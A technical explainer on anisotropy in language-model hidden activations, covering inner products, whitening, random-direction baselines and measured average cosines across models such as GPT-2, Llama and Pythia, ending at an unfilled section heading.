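# Angles between hidden activations in language models: anisotropy and corrected inner products

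## Inner products, angles and hidden activations

A hidden activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for one piece of text at one stage of its processing. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their outputs, often treat each list as an arrow from the origin and compare two lists by the angle between their arrows. They take a small angle to mean that the activations are similar and a right angle to mean that they are unrelated. This practice relies on the fact that two arrows picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. In trained models, however, the angles between activations from unrelated texts are often clearly smaller, an unevenness that researchers call anisotropy. In response, several groups have replaced the ordinary inner product, which is used to calculate these angles, with one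 fitted to the model.

### From a token to a hidden activation

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The smallest version of Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 2 has d = 2,304, a vocabulary of 256,128 entries and 26 layers (*Gemma 2*, 2024).

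Each layer changes the vector by addition. For the vector h at one token position, layer l computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention block and f(l) from the feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what the two blocks do. An attention head takes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and multiplies it by learned matrices, which is how information moves from one word to another. The weights themselves come from dot products between transformed vectors. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

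The running sum h is called the residual stream. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the only channel between layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. A hidden activation is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. The small Gemma 2 has 26 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 26,000 hidden activations, each with 2,304 coordinates.

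Before a block uses the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. RMSNorm, which Gemma 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods mostly remove the vector's overall length but keep its direction, which is one reason to look at angles.

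After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into one score per vocabulary token. The score s_i for token i is the dot product of the activation and that token's unembedding vector. The softmax function then gives token i the probability exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j.

### Angles depend on the inner product

The Euclidean inner product of u and v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, u·v = u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d. The length of u is √(u·u). Dividing u·v by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is 0.

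A more general inner product is uᵀSv, where S is a metric matrix. S must be symmetric, so that swapping u and v doesn't change the result, and positive definite, so that every non-zero vector u has a positive length √(uᵀSu). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is still their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and setting S to the identity matrix gives the ordinary dot product.

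Take S with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Orthogonality then moves to different pairs:

| Pair of vectors | Ordinary angle | Angle under S |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | 36.9° |
| (1, 0) and (4, −5) | 51.3° | 90° |

Let B be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose square is S. B sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (4, −5) to (3, −6), and the ordinary dot product of the results is 6 − 6 = 0. In general, uᵀSv = (Bu)·(Bv), and every metric matrix has such a square root, written S^(1/2). Choosing S therefore amounts to choosing the coordinates in which to apply the dot product. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* to carry ordinary Euclidean facts over to a new inner product.

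For any set of up to d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, some choice of S makes all of them mutually orthogonal. A right angle under a corrected inner product is therefore informative only to the extent that S was chosen for some other good reason.

### Mean, covariance and whitening

Several corrected inner products use an S computed from a reference sample, a set of activations collected by running the model on text. Four made-up activations in two dimensions are enough to show the quantities involved.

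| Activation | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (3, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The mean is (3, 1), and centring subtracts it from every activation. (LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it takes that mean over the coordinates of a single vector, so it does not centre a sample.) Before centring, the six pairs of activations are between 11° and 45° apart, because all four vectors point in similar directions. After centring, four pairs are at 90° and two at 180°. Centred vectors always sum to zero, so some of them have to oppose each other in a sample this small, though not in a large one.

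The covariance matrix C records how the centred coordinates vary together. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of centred coordinates i and j, so the diagonal entries are the variances. For the four activations, C has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the zeros mean that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) works through a sample of 800 points with variances of about 0.95 and 3.43 and an off-diagonal entry of −0.88, so a high value in one coordinate tends to go with a low value in the other.

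The second-moment matrix is the same average without the centring, and it equals C plus the product of the mean with itself, μμᵀ. Here its rows are (11, 3) and (3, 1.5). The 11 is the sum of a variance of 2 and a squared mean of 9, while the off-diagonal 3 comes entirely from the mean. Authors do not always say which of the two matrices they use. Feucht notes that ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, uses an uncentred matrix built from 100,000 sampled vectors.

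Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns the covariance matrix into the identity, so that the sample has variance 1 in every direction. In the example, it divides the first coordinate by √2 and the second by √0.5. When coordinates are correlated, the usual choice is to multiply by C^(−1/2). Feucht describes other choices that differ from this one by a rotation, which doesn't change angles. All of them give the same inner product as the metric matrix S = C⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which the sample varies more.

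A metric matrix stretches and rotates the space but leaves the origin in place, so it cannot centre the activations. Under C⁻¹ without centring, the angle between the raw activations (5, 1) and (1, 1) increases from 34° to 42°, whereas with centring it is 180°. Both procedures are called whitening, but they can give very different angles for the same pair.

### The baseline: random directions

Whether an angle is surprising depends on the angle we would expect between unrelated vectors. The standard reference is a pair of directions drawn independently and uniformly at random in d dimensions.

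Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give a short argument for the size of the cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions. We can rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate x₁ of the other vector. That vector has length 1, so its squared coordinates sum to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/d. Positive and negative values of x₁ are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

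For d = 2,304, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/48, or 0.021. Near 90°, a small change in cosine is about the same size as the change in angle in radians, so the standard deviation of the angle is about 1.2°. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with d = 3,584, it is just under 1°.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions, every angle from 0° to 180° is equally likely. As d grows, the density concentrates around 90° and approaches a normal curve. In 2,304 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.4° of a right angle, and a pair at 80° would be more than eight standard deviations out. Cai and colleagues also derive a formula for the smallest angle in a set of random directions. For 10,000 directions in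 2,304 dimensions, it gives a smallest angle of around 83°, even though they form about 50 million pairs.

The 1.2° applies to single pairs. An average over many pairs should be much closer to 90°, typically about 0.04° away for 1,000 independent pairs. An average of 85° over many activations therefore rules out uniform random directions. It doesn't identify the cause, since a shared offset and a few dominant coordinates, for example, can both produce such a departure.

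### What interpretability wants from angles

Much of the field works with concept directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a male-to-female direction. More generally, a hidden activation would be a sum of the directions for the concepts present, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present.

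Suppose the concept directions w₁, w₂, … have length 1 and the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. Its dot product with w₁ is x₁ plus a term x_j(w_j·w₁) for each other concept j. If the directions are orthogonal, the extra terms are zero and the dot product is exactly x₁. If x₂ is 10 and w₂ has a cosine of 0.02 with w₁, the second concept adds an error of 0.2. At a cosine of 0.5 the error is 5, which could easily be larger than x₁ itself.

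At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, and a language model plausibly deals with far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition works because rare features seldom occur together, so the errors described in the previous paragraph seldom arise, and because the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a fixed small bound grows exponentially with d. Elhage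 and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space depends on how they are placed. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) considers Llama 2 7B (d = 4,096) and allows cosines up to 0.0645, which corresponds to angles within 3.7° of 90°. A formula fitted to random vectors gives about 277 directions, while one fitted to vectors that an optimiser had pushed apart gives about 40 million. The optimised sets contained at most 32,000 vectors, so the larger figure is a long extrapolation, but the gap makes it plausible that training finds arrangements that random placement would not.

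Steering applies the same picture in reverse. Researchers add a concept direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, hoping to shift the output towards that concept without affecting others, but any overlap with other directions causes side effects. Similarity search relies on angles most directly, since it ranks vectors by their cosine with a query. Guha searched token embeddings with king − man + woman and, after excluding tokens that contained "king", "woman" or "women", found "queen" in the top 40 but not in first place. Analogy results also vary with the test used. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

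The linear picture also has exceptions, such as the days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle in some models. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

### Activations are not concept directions

The argument for orthogonality in superposition concerns concept directions. Most measurements of angles concern whole activations, and the two can come apart completely.

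Hu and colleagues write each activation as a sum of underlying units with weights that are zero or positive. If the units have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, the dot product of two activations is the sum, over units, of the product of their weights, which is never negative. So no two activations are more than 90° apart, and they are 90° apart only if no unit has a positive weight in both. With three such units, the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) both have a large weight on the first unit and are 26° apart. Even if concepts are perfectly orthogonal, then, the activations of two texts are less than 90° apart whenever the texts share a concept, as most do.

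Conversely, two orthogonal activations can both have a component along the same concept direction. Suppose the concept directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. An activation that uses only the first direction is orthogonal to one that uses only the second, but both are 45° from the diagonal.

Angles between concept directions can also differ from angles between raw activations because of subtraction. A concept direction is often the difference between two activations, or between two averages, so any offset that all activations share cancels out. In raw activations the offset remains, and it can make the angle between every pair small. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) observes that activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction, so averaging the activations for a desired behaviour yields the behaviour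 plus the offset. The paper removes the offset by subtracting the mean activation of a broader dataset. On GPT-J, an older open model, this improved steering at the best layer but not at every layer.

Guha measured near-orthogonality in a third set of vectors, token embeddings, but only hypothesises that it extends to features inside the network, because normalisation and the learned weights of later layers could impose different constraints there.

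## Measured angles across the layers of trained models

Hidden activations may not be nearly orthogonal even when the token embeddings are. Measured layer by layer, the average angle between activations from unrelated texts is nearly always below 90°, but how far below varies widely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports average cosines that correspond to about 78° in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and about 37° in Pythia 6.9B, two open models of similar size. Part of this variation is a real difference between models, and the rest comes from the choice of measure and of which vectors to compare.

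### What the common measures pick up

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of activations from one layer. It is close to 0 when the activations spread evenly over all directions and 1 when they all point the same way. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) uses both this average and the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. The ratio is near 0 when the activations point in all directions, because they cancel out when averaged.

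For activations of equal length, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is the square of the mean-norm ratio. Let u₁, …, u_N be the activations scaled to length 1. The squared length of their mean is the sum of u_i·u_j over all i and j, divided by N², which is this average cosine. The self-pairs hardly matter when N is large.

The results of Diera and colleagues fit this well. In the three models they studied, all trained on program code, the lowest average cosines across the layers were 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94. The lowest mean-norm ratios were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, whose squares are 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94. Reporting both measures therefore adds little unless some activations are much longer than others, because the long ones then dominate the mean.

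Rudman and colleagues (2022), in *IsoScore*, proposed a different kind of measure, based on the covariance matrix. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the sample along its principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. Then r = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) is the effective number of directions in which the sample varies. It equals k when k directions have the same variance and the others have none. IsoScore simplifies to (r − 1)/(d − 1), so it runs from 0, when all the variance lies along one line, to 1, when the variance is equal in every direction.

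The four made-up activations used earlier to illustrate centring show how differently these measures behave:

| Measure | Raw activations | Centred activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of pairs | 0.88 | −0.33 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.96 | 0 |
| IsoScore | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Adding the same vector to every activation does not change IsoScore, because IsoScore is computed from the covariance matrix, which does not depend on the mean. A perfectly round cloud of activations far from the origin therefore scores 1, even though the angles between the activations are all small.

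The average cosine has the opposite weakness, since it can be low even when activations are spread very unevenly. If activations form ten tight clusters of equal size, each at right angles to the others, the average cosine is 0.1, which suggests near isotropy even though every activation points in almost the same direction as a tenth of the sample. With two such clusters on opposite sides of the origin, the average is about 0 although all the activations lie along one line. The mean-norm ratio detects neither pattern, for the same reason.

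### The first layer profiles

*How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the average cosine between the activations of random words a standard measurement. It covered BERT (a Google transformer that reads text in both directions), GPT-2 (OpenAI's left-to-right model) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). In all three, the average was clearly above 0 at every layer after the input. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6, or 53°, in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT's average changed less regularly across layers and was higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

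These values affect how a cosine should be read as a measure of similarity. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, give the example of two words with a cosine of 0.9 in a space where random pairs average 0.95. Despite the high cosine, the two words are less similar than the average random pair. Following Ethayarajh, they therefore subtract the layer's random-word average from every similarity they report.

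They also compared four models that each have 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so neither depth nor dimension can explain the differences between them. Using 1,000 random words, they found higher average cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet, which they class as one-directional, than in BERT and ELECTRA, which are bidirectional. In BERT and XLNet, the average rose steadily from layer to layer.

ELECTRA had the clustering problem. Its average cosine was low, but Bihani and Rayz found dense, well-separated clusters when they plotted the two main directions of its activations. The ten directions of greatest variance accounted for 17–24% of the total variance in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2, where most of it lay along a single direction in the middle layers. Even BERT is far from isotropic by this measure, since any ten directions would account for only 1.3% if variance were equal in all 768.

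### Entity names in fourteen models

Hu and colleagues conducted the broadest recent survey of angles, covering 14 models: GPT-2 in three sizes, GPT-J, Pythia in four sizes, Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 in two sizes. They drew 128 entities at random from WikiData, a public database of facts. The prompts in their data are bare names, such as "Danielle Darrieux" or "Edwin of Northumbria". For each name they recorded the hidden activation at the last token, because earlier work on factual recall found that models retrieve information about an entity at that position.

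At each layer this gives 128 activations, which Hu and colleagues count as 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs. This counts every pair twice and includes each activation paired with itself, so there are only 8,128 distinct pairs. The self-pairs have an angle of 0°, but including them would lower an average of 90° by only 0.7°.

The researchers computed the cosine of each pair with the Euclidean inner product, converted it to an angle and plotted the distribution of angles. They show every layer for 11 of the models, and in all of them the centre of the distribution is clearly below 90°. They call this representation shift. They describe the shift as marked but do not list averages, so the survey is better evidence of its prevalence than of its size. All 14 models are left-to-right transformers trained to predict the next token, so the survey covers only one broad type of model.

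Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with larger samples for the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, and the centre stayed where it was. This is good evidence that 128 entities are enough. But the average angle of a random sample settles down as the sample grows, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the result doesn't confirm their interpretation that all activations are attracted towards the same direction. The ten perpendicular clusters described above would also give a stable average, of about 81°.

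The prompts may also contribute to the shift, since shared concepts alone can reduce the angle between activations below 90°. The 128 prompts are all names of only a few tokens with no surrounding sentence, so their activations plausibly have a good deal in common even if the entities they name can fairly be called unrelated.

### Average cosines in Llama, Mistral and Pythia

Schulte and Rügamer report cosines for two of the same models. They were studying intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a dataset. Common estimates of it rise and fall over the layers of a network, and they measured cosines to test one possible explanation. They ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and took the activation at the last token of each prompt.

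The average cosine between activations for different prompts was around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 for Pythia. All three models have 4,096 dimensions, in which the cosine of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.016. Even a cosine of 0.2 is about 13 standard deviations above that mean.

Average cosines of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to angles of 78° and 37°. These are not quite the same as average angles, which a distribution like that of Hu and colleagues shows. If half of all pairs were at 0° and half at 90°, the average angle would be 45°, but the average cosine would be 0.5, which corresponds to 60°. The difference is small when most pairs have similar angles.

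In all three models the average cosine changed little from layer to layer, whereas Ethayarajh found that it rose steeply in GPT-2. The exception was the last layer, where it dropped, most sharply in Pythia. The last-layer activations were recorded after the final normalisation step, and Schulte and Rügamer attribute the drop to that step. Its learned constants scale each coordinate differently, which can widen the angles between vectors. Last-layer angles can therefore differ a lot depending on whether a study records activations before or after this step.

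The arrangement of activations can change across layers even when the average cosine stays flat. Schulte and Rügamer found that distances between neighbouring activations grew over the layers, closely in parallel with the activations' lengths, so the whole cloud expanded. They also measured how evenly the variance was spread by centring the activations, taking the share p_i of the total variance along each principal direction, and computing the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is high when many directions have similar shares. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again in the later ones. The average cosine does not capture these changes, so it is worth reporting a variance-based measure alongside it.

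### Token embeddings

The vectors that enter the first layer are often much closer to orthogonal. Guha computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in each of 45 open models and summarised each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. This value was below 0.1 in 31 of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.055, so the mean must be lower and the typical pair more than 86° apart. Random directions in the same number of dimensions would give 0.031. The distributions lean slightly towards positive cosines, and the longer tail on that side contains pairs of related tokens such as "cat" and "cats".

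In the other 14 models, the result was above 0.2, and the mean cosines were typically between 0.1 and 0.9. This group includes both Gemma 2 models in the survey by Hu and colleagues, at 0.35 for the 2-billion-parameter version and 0.40 for the 9-billion one. Nearly all of the 14 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Guha suggests that serving both purposes discourages the near-orthogonal arrangement seen elsewhere. This can't be the full explanation, because a few models with a shared matrix, including the largest Gemma 2, have nearly orthogonal embeddings, and some models with separate matrices do not.

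For Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine is below 0.055 for token embeddings and about 0.2 for hidden activations. The layers may not be what produces this difference, because the two samples are not comparable. Guha's average counts every entry in the vocabulary once, whereas a sample of last-token activations contains whichever tokens happen to end the prompts. If 45% of prompts ended in a full stop, about 20% of pairs would start from identical embeddings, which is enough to produce an average cosine of 0.2 before the first layer. A fair comparison would use the embeddings of the same last tokens as the hidden activations.

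### Why studies disagree

| Study | Vectors compared | Model | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha | Token embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B | below 0.055 | above 86° |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last token of Wikipedia prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | about 0.2 | 78° |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last token of Wikipedia prompts | Pythia 6.9B | about 0.8 | 37° |
| Diera and colleagues | Average over all tokens of a program | CodeLlama 7B | 0.74–0.97 | 42°–14° |
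| Diera and colleagues | Average over all tokens of a program | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.84–0.95 | 33°–18° |
| Diera and colleagues | Average over all tokens of a program | StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 20°–11° |

Each code model's range covers the values measured across its layers. CodeLlama is least anisotropic around its middle layers, and none of the three models has a measured angle close to 90° in any layer.

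Cosines between activations depend heavily on whether the activations come from one prompt or from many. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that cosines between tokens in the same prompt rise over the layers of Llama. Schulte and Rügamer point out that this rise, which seems to contradict the flat profile, is expected within a prompt because attention repeatedly mixes information between the tokens. Last tokens of separate prompts never exchange information, so any similarity between them must come from the model's general tendencies or from similar content.

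Pooling, the practice of averaging the activations of all tokens in a text, has an even stronger effect. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector, common to all texts, and an independent deviation that averages to zero. Averaging n tokens leaves the fixed vector as it was and divides the mean squared length of the deviation by n. If single tokens from different texts have an average cosine of c, the pooled vectors have a cosine of about

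nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Starting from c = 0.2, this gives a cosine of 0.71 for 10 tokens and 0.96 for 100. The angle falls from 78° to 44° and then to 16° with no change in the model. Tokens in one text share a topic and a style, so they are not independent, and the actual increase should be slower. Still, the high values for the code models are about what pooling would produce from much lower single-token cosines. The choice of programs probably raises the values further, because they all solve competitive programming problems.

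The formula also implies that pooled cosines depend on text length. In the dataset that Diera and colleagues used, the average solution ranges from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. The more two programming languages differed in average length, the lower the cosine between their average vectors tended to be, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.24 to 0.49. Length mattered more for the similarity between code and English descriptions of the problems. The correlation between this similarity and a language's average length reached 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder, though it stayed below 0.25 in StarEncoder.

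These last correlations rest on only 11 programming languages, which differ in more than the length of their solutions. Diera and colleagues repeated the comparison with centred activations, using only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the spread in average length from sixfold to 1.6-fold. Python, the language with the shortest solutions, was still among the closest to English, so some of the raw correlation probably reflects the languages themselves. A study that compares pooled vectors from texts of very different lengths still needs a control like this to separate the effect of length from that of language.

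A single position can also distort the result. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it is identical across texts that begin with the same start marker. Suppose this activation is 100 times as long as the others, the others point evenly in all directions, and each text has 20 tokens. The average cosine between randomly chosen single activations is then about 0.0025, because only one pair in 400 consists of two first positions. The mean-norm ratio for the same activations is 0.84, and the cosine between pooled texts is 0.998. Depending on the measure, these activations look almost perfectly isotropic or almost perfectly aligned, and leaving out the first position would remove the effect.

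Sampling the last token mostly avoids this problem, except when the prompt is a single token with no start marker, because the last position is then also the first. A sample of bare entity names may include a few such prompts.

The effect of model type is harder to assess because studies rarely vary it alone. Bihani and Rayz found bidirectional models less anisotropic than left-to-right ones, yet StarEncoder, which is bidirectional, has the highest cosines of the three code models. This shows that reading in both directions doesn't guarantee wide angles, but it doesn't refute the earlier pattern, because StarEncoder is also far smaller than the other two models, with 145 million parameters against about 7 billion.

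Schulte and Rügamer provide the cleanest comparison between model families because they used the same prompts, position and number of dimensions for all three models. Pooling, text length and subject matter therefore can't explain the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. The models split text into tokens differently, which could affect the last position somewhat, but a gap of 40° most likely reflects how Pythia's activations are arranged. Three models are too few to tell which difference in architecture or training is responsible.

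## Splitting the measured angles into a mean, a few coordinates and clusters

An average angle of 78° or 37° summarizes thousands of pairs of activations, and very different arrangements can produce the same average. Researchers have traced it to a shared mean, individual coordinates, a few unusual tokens and clusters. Each explanation suggests a different correction, and a correction that works for one arrangement can make the angles worse in another.

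### The mean accounts for the whole average

If every activation is scaled to length 1 and m is the mean of the resulting unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is |m|². This follows from the identity that links the average cosine to the mean-norm ratio. The average cosine is 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, so m has length √0.2 ≈ 0.45. In Pythia 6.9B the average is 0.8 and the length is 0.89. Subtracting m leaves remainders whose squared lengths average 1 − |m|², so a typical remainder has length 0.89 in Llama and 0.45 in Pythia.

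This holds for any dataset, whatever produced the mean, and it doesn't imply that every activation contains the same offset. An average of 0.2 could arise because every activation has a component of 0.45 along one direction. It could also arise because 45% of the activations lie exactly along that direction and the other 55% are orthogonal to it and to each other, as in the earlier example of prompts that end in a full stop.

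Subtracting m works well in the first case, where it removes the common component and leaves the remainders. In the second case, it gives the 55% a new component of −0.45. Two of them then have a dot product of 0.2 and squared lengths of 1.2, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.17 and their angle falls from 90° to 80°.

### What centring removes

The clearest early results on centring come from static word vectors, which represent a word by the same vector in every context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that across several sets of these vectors, the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. The ratio was 0.34 for word2vec and 0.38 for GloVe. If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosines would be the squares of these ratios, 0.11 and 0.14. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*,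 later measured average cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 for versions of word2vec and GloVe.

Mu and Viswanath found that much of what remained after centring lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions, so the vectors were still not isotropic. Their method subtracts the mean, finds the principal directions of the centred vectors, and removes each vector's component along the top few. As a rule of thumb, it removes d/100 directions from d-dimensional vectors. To measure the effect, they summed exp(c·v) over all word vectors v for different unit vectors c, and divided the smallest sum by the largest. This ratio is 1 when the sum is the same for every c. It rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

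They also compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity on seven datasets. The rank correlation, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by an average of 1.0 point for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. Only one of the 14 comparisons got worse, by 2.6 points. The top two deleted directions track word frequency, which has little to do with meaning, so deleting them plausibly helps. But the comparison removes the mean and the top directions together, so it doesn't show how much centring contributes on its own.

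Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) attributed anisotropy in transformers to the vectors drifting in a common direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) tests whether the average cosine and the length of the mean activation rise and fall together across layers. They generally do in language models that read words and word fragments, though not in GPT-2. The relation fails in some speech models and in most convolutional image networks.

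These exceptions are weaker evidence against drift than they seem, because the test uses the mean of the unscaled activations. Doubling every activation doubles the length of that mean but changes no angle, so a change in overall length between layers can hide the relation between the mean's length and the average cosine. If the activations were scaled to unit length, the relation would be exact in every model, because the average cosine would be |m|² by definition, where m is the mean of the unit vectors. Saying that the vectors share a common drift therefore nearly restates that their average cosine is high, and the drift still needs an explanation.

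Centring also largely determines the new average cosine. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1) over distinct pairs. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. This equals the sum of their individual squared lengths plus all the inner products between different vectors, so the inner products must cancel the squared lengths. For 128 vectors, the average cosine is −0.008, which corresponds to an angle of 90.5°, whatever the model has learned. The paper therefore withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same researchers and suggests judging the arrangement by how widely the individual cosines vary.

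### A few coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the average cosine comes from the whole vector or from a few coordinates. The cosine of u and v is a sum of d terms, with coordinate k contributing u_k v_k / (|u||v|). The average of this term over all pairs is m_k², the square of the k-th coordinate of the mean unit vector. The decomposition therefore describes the same mean as before and also shows how much of it lies in each coordinate.

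They estimated these shares from 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia, in four models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. One of the models, RoBERTa, is a variant of BERT. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each model.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of three largest | r² without largest | r² without three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
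| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

If all coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine, each would account for 0.13% of it. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The concentration is weaker in some earlier layers. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for example, the three largest coordinates account for 67% of an average cosine of 0.46.

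Removing the five largest coordinates reduced the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. A cosine of 0.25 still corresponds to an angle of 76°, about seven standard deviations from the average for random directions in that many dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy an artefact of these coordinates, but the coordinates explain most of the effect in these models, not all of it.

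The last two columns of the table address whether the largest coordinates affect how pairs rank by similarity. A coordinate that has the same large value for every token makes all cosines high but hardly affects the ranking, while one that varies a lot can determine it. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines of the full vectors with the cosines after removing the largest coordinates. The square of this correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the full cosines that the reduced ones can account for.

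In GPT-2's final layer, the largest coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, yet without it r² is still 0.82. That coordinate mainly raises the level. Removing two more reduces r² to 0.23, so those two do much more to determine which pairs look similar. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate determines both the level and the ranking. (The paper also reports r² after removing five coordinates. For the four transformers, these figures match those for three to every printed digit in every layer, which looks like an error, so the results for one and three are the safer ones to rely on.)

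It would be reasonable for large coordinates to dominate a similarity measure if the model relied on them equally heavily. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by zeroing one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in the model's predicted word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The coordinates that contributed most to the cosine did not have correspondingly large effects on the predictions. Zeroing them often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate, but the effect was tiny in GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between contribution to the cosine and effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT's final layer.

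The test covers only the late layers of small models, so it doesn't establish that large coordinates are generally unimportant. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) selects the coordinates with the largest magnitudes on text from a particular domain and reports that steering only those works better than steering the whole vector. Some large coordinates may therefore carry information about the subject of a text, and a repair that suppresses them would discard it.

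All of these shares depend on the coordinate system. Rotating the whole space preserves every Euclidean angle, but a random rotation would spread the mean over hundreds of coordinates and leave no outliers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the architecture gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to be special, although in practice they are. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the optimiser used in training.

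### Massive activations and attention sinks

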